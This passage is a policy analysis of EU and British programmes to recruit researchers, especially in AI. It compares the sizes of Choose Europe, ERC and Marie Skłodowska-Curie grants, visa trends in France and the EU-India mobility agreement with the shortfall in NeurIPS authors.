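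Some Chinese researchers who might once have come to Britain now prefer to stay at home, but Britain has refused others through vetting. This is a reason to be careful about saying, in the argument about China's rise, that Chinese researchers "choose" not to come.

### What the EU offers

In May 2025 the European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. Much of the money goes through the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists in any field. A researcher who moves to Europe with an ERC grant can now ask for up to €2 million extra to set up a laboratory, double the previous limit. The ERC has also created larger grants of up to €7 million over seven years, with money for about 30 in the first round.

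The length of these grants may matter as much as the amount. Most research grants last five years or less, and a professor who gives up a permanent American post wants to know what happens after the grant ends. To help retain younger researchers, a €22.5 million pilot supports institutions that promise them a longer-term job after their initial grant. The larger grants are mainly meant to attract researchers.

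Britain can benefit from some of this money. It rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024, so an American with an ERC grant can take it to Oxford as easily as to Munich. A researcher recruited through Choose Europe could therefore be counted in Britain's figures instead of the EU's.

Applications for EU research funding have risen. The European Research Council received about 3,300 proposals for its 2025 grants for senior scientists, 31% more than the year before. The number from researchers based in the US rose sharply, but only to 114. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the EU's main scheme for postdocs, received 17,058 applications in 2025, up 65%, and had money for about 1,600, fewer than one in ten. These increases overstate the new interest from abroad, because many applicants were already in Europe and AI tools have made applications quicker to write.

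These numbers suggest that Europe lacks funded posts more than willing candidates. Advertising the EU more would mostly add applicants for the same posts. Similarly, Aix-Marseille University's Safe Place for Science programme offered about 20 posts to scientists leaving the US and drew 298 applications, 135 of them from Americans.

#### The AI plans and the agreement with India

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing power, data and getting companies to use AI. Its talent measures include an academy for AI skills, fellowships and help for skilled workers from outside the EU. The Apply AI Strategy, published that October and backed by about €1 billion, concentrates on adoption in fields such as health care and manufacturing. Both should produce more engineers who can apply AI in hospitals and factories, but few additional researchers who publish at NeurIPS.

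India is a promising place to recruit, given how few researchers now leave China and how many Indian-trained people already work on AI in the EU. In January 2026 the EU and India agreed on a framework to make it easier for students, researchers and skilled workers to move, and the EU is setting up an office in India to guide technology workers through the rules. But each member state still decides how many workers to admit and issues its own visas, so an engineer who gets good advice from the EU's office may still wait months for an appointment at a national consulate. It is too early for evidence of any effect.

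#### France in 2025

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the launch of Choose Europe at the Sorbonne in Paris, and France promised €100 million of its own to attract foreign scientists. But in the same year, the number of talent visas France issued fell by 7.9%, and visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9%.

The 8% fall in talent visas doesn't prove that fewer scientists came, because the route also covers executives, founders and artists. A weak job market could explain much of the fall, since companies that aren't hiring don't need visas. A grant announced in May would also rarely bring anyone before the following year. Talent visas fell less than ordinary work visas, which might be the effect of a policy of favouring the highly skilled. The recruitment campaign was far too small to reverse the trend, because thousands of people use the route and a few dozen extra scientists can't offset the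 fall.

### How the schemes compare with the gaps

The number of people that each scheme can fund is small, and most of the schemes are open to every science.

| Scheme | People funded | Fields | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent Fund (Britain) | 60–80 over five years | several | attraction |
| Spärck scholarships (Britain) | 100 over four years | AI | training |
| AI doctoral centres (Britain) | roughly 700 in all | AI | training |
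| Larger ERC grants (EU and partners) | about 30 in the first round | all | attraction |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdocs (EU and partners) | about 1,600 in 2025 | all | attraction and training |
| Safe Place for Science (Marseille) | about 20 | all | attraction |

Britain would need about 140 more first authors at NeurIPS to match the American rate per head. If everyone the Global Talent Fund brings in worked on AI and published a first-author paper there each year, Britain would close about half of that gap. Since the Fund covers several fields, it will more likely close a twentieth of the gap.

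Britain would have needed about 1,150 more authors in 2025 to keep its 2019 share among the eight largest countries, or about 420 more if DeepMind's authors are left out of the 2019 figure. At the Fund's average of about £770,000 per researcher, recruiting 420 would cost over £300 million, and the number needed would rise each year as the conference grew.

The EU has further to go than Britain, and would need about 940 more first authors just to match Britain's rate per head. If one in 20 of the 2025 Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellows worked on machine learning, that would be 80 people, some of them already in Europe and some moving to Britain or Switzerland.

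Ordinary rules affect many more researchers than any fund does. In 2022 alone, Britain's security checks turned away at least 13 times as many people as the Global Talent Fund expects to bring in over five years. Counting recruits slightly understates the value of these schemes, because a senior recruit can attract doctoral students and money for years. DeepMind began with three founders, though no fund can plan on finding another three like them.
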